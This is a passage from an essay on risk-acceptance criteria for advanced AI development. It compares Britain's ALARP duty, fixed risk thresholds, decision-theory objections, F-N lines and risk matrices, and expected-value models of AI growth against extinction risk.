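A second site might have 9,000 neighbours who each face a yearly risk of death of one in a million. Removing that risk for 20 years would also save 0.18 expected lives. Here the factor is 1, so the owner may refuse a measure that costs £400,000, or about £2.2 million per expected life saved. The owner of the chemical works must spend £1 million to save the same number of lives, or about £5.6 million per expected life saved, so no fixed value of a life produces both decisions.

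Someone trying to save the most lives with a fixed budget would spend it at the second site first. The case for ALARP is that the neighbours of the chemical works each bear a hundred times as much risk, and it seems unfair to leave them at that risk just because protecting other people would be cheaper. The extra weight also helps protect against owners who underestimate a risk.

ALARP also differs from a threshold rule, because getting below a line is not enough to satisfy the duty. Between the two boundaries, the owner must compare the cost of each further measure with the risk it would reduce.

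The calculation omits the value of the chemicals. Fingleton explains that people tolerate industrial risks because the activities bring benefits, but that the ALARP comparison does not explicitly include these wider benefits. HSE's guidance leaves them to the government. The rule therefore mostly determines how safely an owner must carry out an activity, not whether the activity is worth doing, and a useless factory could meet it.

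### What ALARP would require of an AI developer

HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* states that the detailed ALARP guidance was written for work that is too unusual to have established good practice or that carries a risk of disaster. Advanced AI fits both descriptions. Koessler and colleagues list ALARP as one possible criterion for judging whether a risk is acceptable. They also argue that anyone who sets a risk threshold for AI must decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, which is what the disproportion factor specifies.

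Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino apply similar reasoning to AI in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). An early draft of the Act required developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this unworkable and defend a reasonableness test that allows for costs and benefits, drawing on negligence law and medical device regulation. The final Act requires developers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", which is closer to Asquith's "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable".

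OpenAI's monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, makes a good test case. Suppose that running those models costs £1 billion a year, so that monitoring costs £200 million. At £2 million per life and a factor of 10, ALARP would require the monitoring if it saved at least

£200 million / (£2 million × 10) = 10 expected lives a year.

ALARP would require the monitoring if it cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would kill a million people by at least 1 in 100,000. A plain cost-benefit test would require a cut of at least 1 in 10,000. Anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously would probably expect monitoring to achieve at least the smaller cut, so ALARP would very likely require it. The calculation leaves out delays and false alarms, which a developer could add as "time" and "trouble".

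A developer under this duty would also have to do more for models below its capability thresholds. Google and Meta treat such models as acceptably safe without further safeguards, but ALARP would still require a cheap safeguard that removed some of the remaining risk. Google's proportionality test resembles the comparison that ALARP requires but lacks its bias towards safety, so Google could refuse a safeguard whose cost only slightly exceeded its benefit. Meta's promise to secure Critical models as far as is "commercially practicable" could be weaker still if it depends on what Meta can afford, since HSE does not accept an employer's lack of money as a reason for doing less.

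ALARP would also change how one developer's safeguards affect its competitors. British inspectors normally start from "relevant good practice", the established standards for controlling a risk, and expect an employer to match them or justify an alternative. If OpenAI's monitoring became good practice for AI, other developers would have to adopt something equally good or explain why they hadn't. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a clause that allows it to loosen its own requirements in response to less careful rivals.

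ALARP would be much less useful for deciding whether to release a model at all. In Britain, the unacceptable region stops an employer from justifying a terrible risk by arguing that every remaining safeguard is too expensive. No AI developer has published an equivalent maximum probability, and without one, a company could satisfy the rest of the rule while running a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. A regulator that borrowed ALARP would therefore also need a risk threshold.

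Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, came closer to applying a similar bias to the release decision. Google said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", though it did not put a number on "substantially". ALARP instead applies the margin to safeguards, which an employer may refuse only if their cost far exceeds their benefit.

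### Vagueness

Critics of ALARP object that nobody can tell in advance what is "reasonable". Many people consulted by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) wanted the government to re-evaluate how the industry applies ALARP, particularly because regulators and companies interpret "reasonably practicable" differently. American critics make a similar complaint about "as low as reasonably achievable", the related radiation standard that the NRC plans to abolish. The radiation physicist Emily Caffrey thinks the idea was fair but that in practice it created ambiguity and forced companies to adopt ever stricter protection (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

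Courts do not agree on the test. Some early judgments mention only disproportion, while others require gross disproportion. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about hearing loss among textile workers, Lord Mance called the stricter phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. Fingleton found that lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. In the worked example, whether the owner has to buy the £1 million system depends on which test applies.

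Defenders reply that a flexible duty can cover new technologies without new legislation. In 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the European Commission's claim that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" made British law too lenient to employers. Most employers also never have to calculate a disproportion factor, because they can follow established good practice. This last argument works for scaffolding but is much weaker for AI, where good practice is still forming and companies would have to rely on the vague disproportion test.

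### Excessive caution and the 2025 review

Fingleton's review, which the Prime Minister commissioned to speed up nuclear construction, argues that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet". Companies and inspectors concentrate on reducing risk and forget to ask whether the reduction is reasonably practicable. Each new plant's safety features can become the good practice that inspectors expect of the next.

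The review's best example is a radiation target. ONR started from a broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and assumed that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Dividing one by the other gives

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

People in Britain receive an average of 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR describes 0.02 millisieverts a year as a level at which its inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, but its present guidance calls this figure a "basic safety objective", and companies have treated it as one. The regulator lowered several dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because it had found radiation to be more dangerous.

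The review also describes an inspector who challenged the position of the spent fuel pool in a Japanese-American reactor design. One alternative, a ramp 230 metres long, would have meant redesigning the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a dispute that took considerable time and money. This is a good example of wasteful caution, but not of the legal test causing it, because the review calls the alternatives grossly disproportionate, and the owner could therefore have refused them under the existing law.

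Fingleton largely agrees that the fault is in how people apply ALARP. Companies often give in to regulators because arguing seems more expensive than adding another safeguard. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for lighter earthquake protection at a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months. The review nevertheless recommends replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. One factor in the test would be whether a measure might prevent "a desirable activity", so the rule would take the activity's benefits into account.

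*A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) points out that the proposal could affect safety law far beyond nuclear power because it concerned the 1974 Act. The British Safety Council's *Is workplace health safe in 2026* criticises the review for treating health protection as excessive, and describes the review as part of a wider dislike of precaution among policymakers. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a defender of the review replied that it had identified a problem with the whole system rather than simply blaming regulators for being risk-averse.

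The UK government accepted the review's recommendations in principle, but was more cautious about the legal test in its detailed response. According to its *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than remove the phrase. An expert panel was to clarify by June what counts as tolerable and broadly acceptable for nuclear sites. The government ruled out changing the legal dose limits or the three-region framework, but it plans to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security, so the benefits of nuclear power may count for more in future decisions.

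By 30 September, only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly and some of the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, according to an analysis reported by Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. In its draft, it renames the basic safety objective the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. ONR expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

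### Dependence on estimates

Applying ALARP requires an estimate of how much risk each measure removes. If the safety system at the chemical works reduced the danger by only a tenth as much as its owner believed, the owner would have to spend at most £360,000 on it instead of £3.6 million, and could refuse to spend £1 million. An owner who wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to produce a low estimate.

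To limit this problem, British regulators don't rely on the calculation alone. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis only as part of an argument that risks are ALARP. Under the draft principles, an owner also can't justify a period of unusually high risk solely by its short duration, or by averaging the risk over a longer time. When the danger is great or the probability uncertain, inspectors may focus on how much harm an accident could do.

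Fingleton complains that nuclear companies routinely estimate probabilities but seldom compare a safety measure's reduction in risk with its cost. Most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative. He thinks more cost-benefit analysis would help them resist unreasonable demands, which is plausible for reactors.

For AI, uncertainty about the risk can matter more than the choice of disproportion factor. The top of Anthropic's range for the risk of new biological weapons is 400 times the bottom. Suppose a developer is equally unsure about a safeguard that costs £200 million a year, and thinks it would save between 1 and 400 expected lives a year. At the low end, the safeguard costs 100 times what it is worth, and the developer could refuse it even with a factor of 10. At the high end, it is worth £800 million and passes a plain cost-benefit test. The developer would learn more by narrowing the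 estimate than by debating whether the factor should be 3 or 10. Under the British burden of proof, it would have to install the safeguard in the meantime unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

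## Objections from decision theory to threshold rules

Poor estimates are a problem for any rule that depends on them, including ALARP. Decision theorists also object to fixed limits on risk for a reason that would hold even if every estimate were perfect. They argue that a developer who obeys such a limit can make inconsistent choices. It may switch from one release to another when nothing relevant has changed, do better by not testing its own model, or accept twenty small risks that add up to a total risk it would never have accepted.

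### Independence and continuity

These objections start from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. On this theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. An expected-value rule is one version of this approach.

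In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility. Some of the axioms only require people to rank their options consistently. Threshold rules conflict with two others:

- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a 40% chance of A to a 40% chance of B, provided that the same thing happens in the other 60% of cases.
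- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Independence is appealing because the other 60% of cases are the same either way, so they seem to give no reason to switch. Continuity is more controversial because it implies that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble that might lead to it, which sounds wrong for human extinction. But people constantly accept tiny chances of death for small benefits. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of driving to a pharmacy for a friend's headache, although the trip could end in a fatal crash.

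An absolute cap on catastrophic risk violates continuity because no benefit could make up for any chance of the catastrophe. A 1% limit violates it in another way, because no probability of catastrophe makes releasing and waiting equally good under the rule. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 100, waiting brings 50 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000. At a probability of exactly 1%, the developer may release, with an expected value of 80, but at 1.01% it must wait. An expected-value rule also has a switching point, at 2.5%, but both options are worth 50 there, so a small error in the estimate loses almost no expected value, while the same error at the 1% limit loses about 30.

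Severity cut-offs can produce a similar jump. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson imagines a government that gives absolute priority to avoiding a catastrophe, which it defines as a certain number of patients in intensive care. Suppose the number is 1,000. The government's advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would add at most 999 patients and that the economic gain is worth it. If their least reliable colleague then predicts 1,000, no economic gain could justify avoiding the lockdown, because he might be right.

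Blurring the line doesn't solve the problem. If ten extra patients never turn a lesser harm into a catastrophe, the government could repeatedly accept ten more for a little more money until it reached an outcome it ranked below its starting point. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. That makes a line at extinction easier to defend than one at 50 deaths. California's line at 50 is also less troubling than the line in the government example, because it doesn't forbid anything by itself.

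### How a 1% limit breaks independence

Suppose a developer must keep the probability of catastrophe at or below 1%, and otherwise wants as much benefit as possible. It can make a small release, which carries no risk and brings a benefit of 50, or a full release, which brings 100 but carries a 2% risk. The limit excludes the full release, so the developer makes the small one.

Now suppose each release needs a licence, the developer can apply for only one, and the regulator grants 40% of applications. Nothing happens if the regulator refuses.

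| | Small release: risk | Small release: expected benefit | Full release: risk | Full release: expected benefit | Choice under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence needed | 0 | 50 | 2% | 100 | Small |
| 40% chance of a licence | 0 | 20 | 0.8% | 40 | Full |

The risk of applying for the full release is now only 0.8%, so the developer's preference reverses. An expected-value rule would rank the releases the same way in both rows. With or without the licence, it favours the full release if the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000 and the small release if the loss is 4,000.

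The reversal can also cost the developer money. It would pay a fee to change its application from the small release to the full one. If the licence were granted, it would again face a risk of 2% and would pay a second fee to change back. It would end up with the small release, which it could have had without paying either fee.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a starker case. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but he may take a 1% risk of killing.

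With enough lives at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. If he knew that the loaded chamber was in position, he would have a duty not to. If he knew that it wasn't, he still ought not to, because he would be frightening Amber for nothing. He therefore ought to pull the trigger even though he ought not to in either case. This violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

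Barrington, who wants to build absolute prohibitions into AI systems, thinks Ronnie's choice makes sense. If Ronnie were certain, either the duty would apply or the benefit would disappear, so Ronnie is free to act with something to gain only while uncertain. Barrington also rejects the argument from wasted fees because it assumes that people should judge acts only by their outcomes, which someone with absolute duties denies.

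Someone who believes that imposing a 2% risk on the public wrongs them in a way that a 0.8% risk does not can use this defence. It doesn't help a regulator whose only aim is to reduce harm. A simpler reply is to calculate the risk assuming that the release goes ahead. The full release then has a 2% risk in both rows of the table, and the developer chooses the small release each time.

Capability thresholds avoid the reversal in this way, because doubt about a model's licence does not make the model less capable. The independence objection therefore has little force against the thresholds that OpenAI, Google and Meta use. It matters more for proposals to limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

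### When testing makes the developer worse off

Under an expected-value rule, free information never makes a developer worse off on average, because the developer can always ignore it. A chance constraint removes this guarantee. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which partial information has a negative expected value and perfect information has an even lower one.

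The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of being a dangerous type that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and is otherwise harmless. Its overall risk is 0.8%, so a developer with a 1% limit may release it for a benefit of 100. If a test showed that the model was the dangerous type, its risk would rise to 10% and the limit would block the release.

| | No test | Test that catches half of dangerous models | Perfect test |
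|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the limit blocks release | 0 | 4% | 8% |
| Expected benefit | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0 |

A developer that maximises benefit while keeping risk within the limit would choose no test, even though a perfect test would remove all the danger, and would prefer a worse test to a better one. The developer gains nothing from cutting the risk from 0.8% to zero, since both figures are within the limit.

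A developer that keeps its risk limit but also subtracts expected harm from the benefit has a reason to test for large catastrophes. If a catastrophe would cause harm of 5,000, releasing without a test is worth 100 − 40 = 60, and a perfect test raises this to 92. If the harm would be only 500, releasing without a test is worth 96, more than the 92 with the test, so the developer still prefers not to test. In this example, testing becomes worthwhile when the harm exceeds 1,000.

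Blau's example led to a long argument among specialists in optimisation. Charnes and Cooper (1975), who had introduced chance constraints in the 1950s, disputed the example. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) went further than Blau and called the whole method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". R. Jagannathan later recast such problems as ordinary utility maximisation, which removes the anomaly. The *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) objected that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one, so Blau's example still holds.

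One possible repair is to apply the limit to the developer's whole plan. The plan "test the model, then release it whatever the result" has a risk of 0.8%, so the developer may adopt it and loses nothing by testing. But it could then release a model it knew had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a limit ought to prevent. This repair also brings back the reversal in the licence example, where the plan to apply for the full release had a risk of 0.8%. Applying the limit to the release itself avoids the reversal, but then the developer can lose by testing.

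A developer that must add safeguards only after a test finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to test thoroughly. Suppose the safeguards cost 10 and the model has an 8% chance of being dangerous. A perfect test would raise the developer's expected spending on safeguards from zero to 0.8. Unlike the independence objection, this one applies to the frameworks in use.

The best remedy is to require stronger safeguards unless staff can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. Under that rule, the developer spends 10 on safeguards for an untested model and an average of 0.8 for a tested one, so the test is worth 9.2 to the developer. Compulsory testing, as in the EU Code, also helps, but a developer may still prefer the test that catches half of dangerous models to the one that catches them all. Someone other than the developer therefore needs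 a say in how good the tests are.

### Many small risks

Suppose that a developer makes twenty releases, each with an independent 0.9% risk of catastrophe. Every one of them passes a 1% limit. The probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.991²⁰ ≈ 16.5%.

An expected-value reasoner might accept the same total risk if the benefits were large enough, but would make the same decision about twenty separate releases as about one package with the same total benefits and harms. Under a threshold rule, the decision can depend on how the releases are grouped. If OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models had each carried a 0.9% risk, both would have passed a 1% limit as separate releases, but together they would have exceeded it, at about 1.8%.

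Philosophers found this problem while studying absolute moral prohibitions, such as a ban on killing innocent people. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks how much risk of breaking such a prohibition is acceptable. If no risk is acceptable, almost every action is wrong, because almost any action could harm somebody. If the prohibition covers only actions that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. The remaining option is to forbid actions whose risk exceeds some threshold. But then two actions can each be permissible, whether or not the other takes place, while doing both is forbidden because their combined risk exceeds the threshold.

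Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two skiers, each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them. Shooting a skier is permissible if he is a murderer and absolutely forbidden if he is innocent and merely careless, and the marksman doesn't know which he is. Suppose the permitted risk of shooting an innocent person is 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that if he judges each shot by itself, he may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that passes through both.

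A threshold can also exclude individual safety measures that would pass if assessed together. An upgrade that cuts a reactor's yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 might not be substantial enough for the NRC to order, but ten such upgrades together would clearly qualify.

The natural reply is a cumulative budget, in which each new risk counts against a total. To keep the combined risk of twenty releases at 1%, a developer would have to limit each release to a risk of about 0.05%. Barrington similarly suggests making AI systems less tolerant of risk as they take more of it.

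Huemer objects that cumulative risk budgets give absurd results in criminal justice. Courts convict so many people that any fixed budget for the risk of punishing the innocent would soon run out, even if each conviction were extremely unlikely to be wrong. It is also unclear whose risks should count. If a jury must consider the mistakes that other juries may have made, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If it considers only its own members' past verdicts, two defendants with the same evidence against them could get different verdicts.

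AI developers would face the same question. With a shared budget, a careful company might have to stop because a reckless one had used up the budget. With separate budgets of 1% each, five companies could together create a risk of 4.9%. A regulator could at least divide a shared budget in advance, which nobody can do for juries. The budget also needs a time period, because a limit of 1% a year, renewed for fifty years, allows a total risk of about 39%.

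Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), suggest limiting the risk to each person instead. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than an 8% chance of being wrongly shot. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier must destroy a city.

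A limit on each person's risk is especially unsuitable for catastrophes that could strike everyone at once. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) suggests that the right way to add up risks depends on what people care about. Fairness may require attention to particular individuals, but when a danger is spread evenly over a population, as in a nuclear disaster, officials may care only about the probability that it happens at all. AI catastrophes mostly resemble these evenly spread dangers, so a limit should cover the total risk.

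The accumulation of risk is a serious objection to the current frameworks, since developers have no stated method for judging their total risk. Capability thresholds make this problem worse in one respect, because any number of models may sit just below a threshold without requiring safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a convenient place for a cumulative risk budget, because each covers all the models in use, but they still wouldn't add up the risks from different companies.

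### Ignoring small risks or limiting benefits

Another way to defend absolute prohibitions is to ignore any risk below a certain size. Martin Smith shows the problem with this using a pile of 10 million pills, one of which is poisoned while the rest cure headaches. If people may ignore chances below 1 in 5 million, they may give a friend a pill without considering the poison. But the chance of picking any particular pill is equally small, so someone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would have no outcomes left to consider.

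The result of applying a threshold rule depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. Barrington (2022) also raises this problem in *Deontological decision theory*. An AI developer could split the danger of a biological attack into a hundred scenarios and find each one negligible. To avoid this, it would have to decide how to divide the scenarios before estimating their probabilities, or compare only the total risk with its limit.

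Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, answer the critics within expected utility theory. They cap the total value of lesser goods and give the forbidden outcome a disvalue greater than that cap. For instance, if saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, then no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10% of killing someone innocent.

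Suppose the benefits of all AI models together can never exceed 100, and a catastrophe counts as −10,000. Then no benefit can justify a risk above 1%, and a benefit of 20 justifies only 0.2%. This rule works like a limit but satisfies both independence and continuity, and it never gives the developer a reason to avoid a free test. If earlier benefits count towards the ceiling of 100, the rule also limits the total risk across releases. Twenty releases could not bring more than 100 in total, so together they could not justify risks that sum to more than 1%.

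Counting earlier benefits raises the question of whose benefits to include, as a cumulative budget does. Lee-Stronach points out that if earlier benefits don't count, a donor could make a gift more valuable just by paying it in instalments. A more basic objection is that a ceiling values people's wellbeing unequally, because curing the millionth patient with a model's help adds less value than curing the first. Developers who expect AI to bring enormous benefits would also reject any ceiling low enough to limit what they do.

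### F-N lines and risk matrices

An F-N line limits how often accidents may kill *N* or more people. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines produce inconsistent judgments. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with two imaginary systems, each with a limit of 1/*N* accidents a year. In one system, an accident killing 10 people happens once every 10 years on average. In the other, an accident killing 100 people happens once every 100 years on average. Both systems are exactly at the limit.

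Two systems that are each barely tolerable should be barely tolerable together. The limit for the pair is 2/*N*, which allows 0.2 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths and 0.02 with at least 100, but the pair has only 0.11 and 0.01. This is no more than 55% of the limit. An owner who persuaded inspectors to assess both systems together could raise both accident rates by about 80% and still comply.

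Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that two systems can both just touch the same line even though one causes 7.5 times as many expected deaths as the other. This happens because an inspector compares only the worst point on each system's curve with the line.

Høj also criticises steep lines, such as the Dutch nuclear limit, under which the permitted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths. This implies that an accident killing 1,000 people is a million times as bad as a single death. By the same rule, an AI catastrophe killing a million people would be as bad as a trillion separate deaths, over a hundred times the world's population. If large disasters do extra damage, such as by disrupting a whole society, Høj would prefer analysts to estimate that damage directly.

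Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected harm instead of using an F-N line. A regulator could also keep the line as a first check and require the expected number of deaths alongside it. ALARP already partly addresses this criticism, since the owner's duty to reduce risk continues below the line. The criticism does not affect present AI frameworks, since SaferAI found none that paired a severity with a maximum probability, but it would apply if an AI regulator borrowed an F-N line from the chemical industry.

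Risk matrices are more common than F-N lines in ordinary business. Staff sort each risk into a few categories of likelihood and severity and read a rating from a grid. Suppose the grid divides probabilities at 5% and deaths at 5,000. A risk rates low if it falls below both cutoffs, high if above both, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
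| A | 6% | 1,500 | Medium | 90 |
| B | 4% | 3,500 | Low | 140 |
| C | 1% | 6,500 | Medium | 65 |

Risk B has the lowest rating and the most expected deaths. Choosing at random which risk to deal with first would work better than following the grid. Such errors are especially likely when the most severe risks are also the least probable, which is normal for catastrophes. A matrix also hides large differences within a category, so a 6% chance of 6,000 deaths gets the same "high" rating as a 60% chance of 6 million.

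A risk matrix can still help staff sort hundreds of minor hazards when nobody has good numbers, but it is a poor basis for comparing a few possible catastrophes. If developers that follow the EU Code build their risk tiers from broad categories of likelihood and severity, the tiers will have the same weakness.

### Safeguards instead of bans

In most AI frameworks, crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards, whereas most of these examples assume that a developer above the limit must give up the release. With safeguards, the developer loses less by crossing the threshold. If a release is worth 100 and safeguards reduce that by 10, a model just over the threshold is still worth 90 to the developer, while a ban would reduce its value to zero. The developer therefore also has less reason to avoid a test or bias an estimate.

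More levels would make the jumps smaller still. With ten levels of safeguards that each cost 1 more than the last, an error at any one threshold would cause very little loss. OpenAI has only two levels per risk area, but it can adjust its response within each level, as it did when it paused some work on Astra and let the rest continue. With many levels, however, testers would have to distinguish between models of nearly equal ability, which they can rarely do reliably.

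A graded system still needs a rule for cases where no available safeguard is good enough. In those cases the Seoul commitments require a ban, and most of the frameworks that METR counted had conditions for halting deployment. The objections from decision theory apply to these rules in principle, but they are hard to demonstrate in practice because the companies decide by judgment, not by comparing a probability with a numerical limit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could consider or ignore earlier releases when it decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. This vague wording lets OpenAI avoid the inconsistencies of a strict limit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI has done so.

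## Objections to expected value in catastrophic decisions

Expected-value reasoning avoids the inconsistencies of a strict limit on risk, but it can lead to gambles that most people would call reckless. When researchers apply it to AI as a whole, they sometimes find that going ahead with development has the higher expected value despite a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Some critics object to weighing catastrophic risks against benefits at all, while others object to the numbers used. Only a few of these objections give a developer a reason to adopt a threshold instead.

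### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a probability *δ* of ending humanity. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If *v* stands for this ratio, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

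*δ* × *v* ≤ 10%.

If *δ* is 1%, the society should continue until *v* reaches 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When *γ* is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Setting today's consumption *c* at 1, Jones's formulas give

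*γ* = 1: *v* = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when *c* ≈ 55

*γ* = 2: *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* ≈ 1.57

In the first case, the society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. In the second, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction and a 57% rise in consumption. If *δ* is 2%, it should never start in either case, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones chose both values of *δ* only as illustrations.

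In a second model, the society faces a single extinction risk when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. He compares 10% growth with a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
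|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of human extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the simplest case, with no discounting of the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50% chance of extinction.

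These cut-offs are break-even probabilities, like the ratio *B*/*C* for a single release. They range from 1.9% to 95%, depending on assumptions that nobody can test in advance, so a company could defend almost any decision by choosing its assumptions to fit. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. His model leaves out the option of waiting for better safeguards. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing was sometimes best.

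### Whose lives count

Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each moment, including people not yet born, but gives less weight to later years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who exist now. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

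(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. The next table assumes that safety research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year.

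| Risk today | Best delay | With future years discounted at 3% | Discounted, and life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

If the risk is 20%, a year's research cuts it by two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die while they wait, so a long delay isn't worthwhile. Bostrom expects research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

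Counting future people can reverse the result. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay in building superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence could have saved them all, and the delay cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. That cut saves 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, on average, so the delay loses more of their lives than it saves. But if a trillion people could live in the future, the same cut saves another 10 billion lives in expectation.

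In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom presents his focus on existing people as one perspective among several and does not derive a policy from it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the paper's support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper objected more specifically that people alive today also want the world not to end, a preference that a count of their remaining years leaves out.

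The disagreement about future people doesn't favour a threshold over weighing, because a regulator setting a risk limit also has to decide whose lives it protects. But it does mean a developer should say whom it counts before claiming that benefits exceed costs. Anthropic's policy refers to "the world at large", which may or may not include future generations.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

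If the stakes are large enough, an expected-value rule lets a tiny probability outweigh everything else. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

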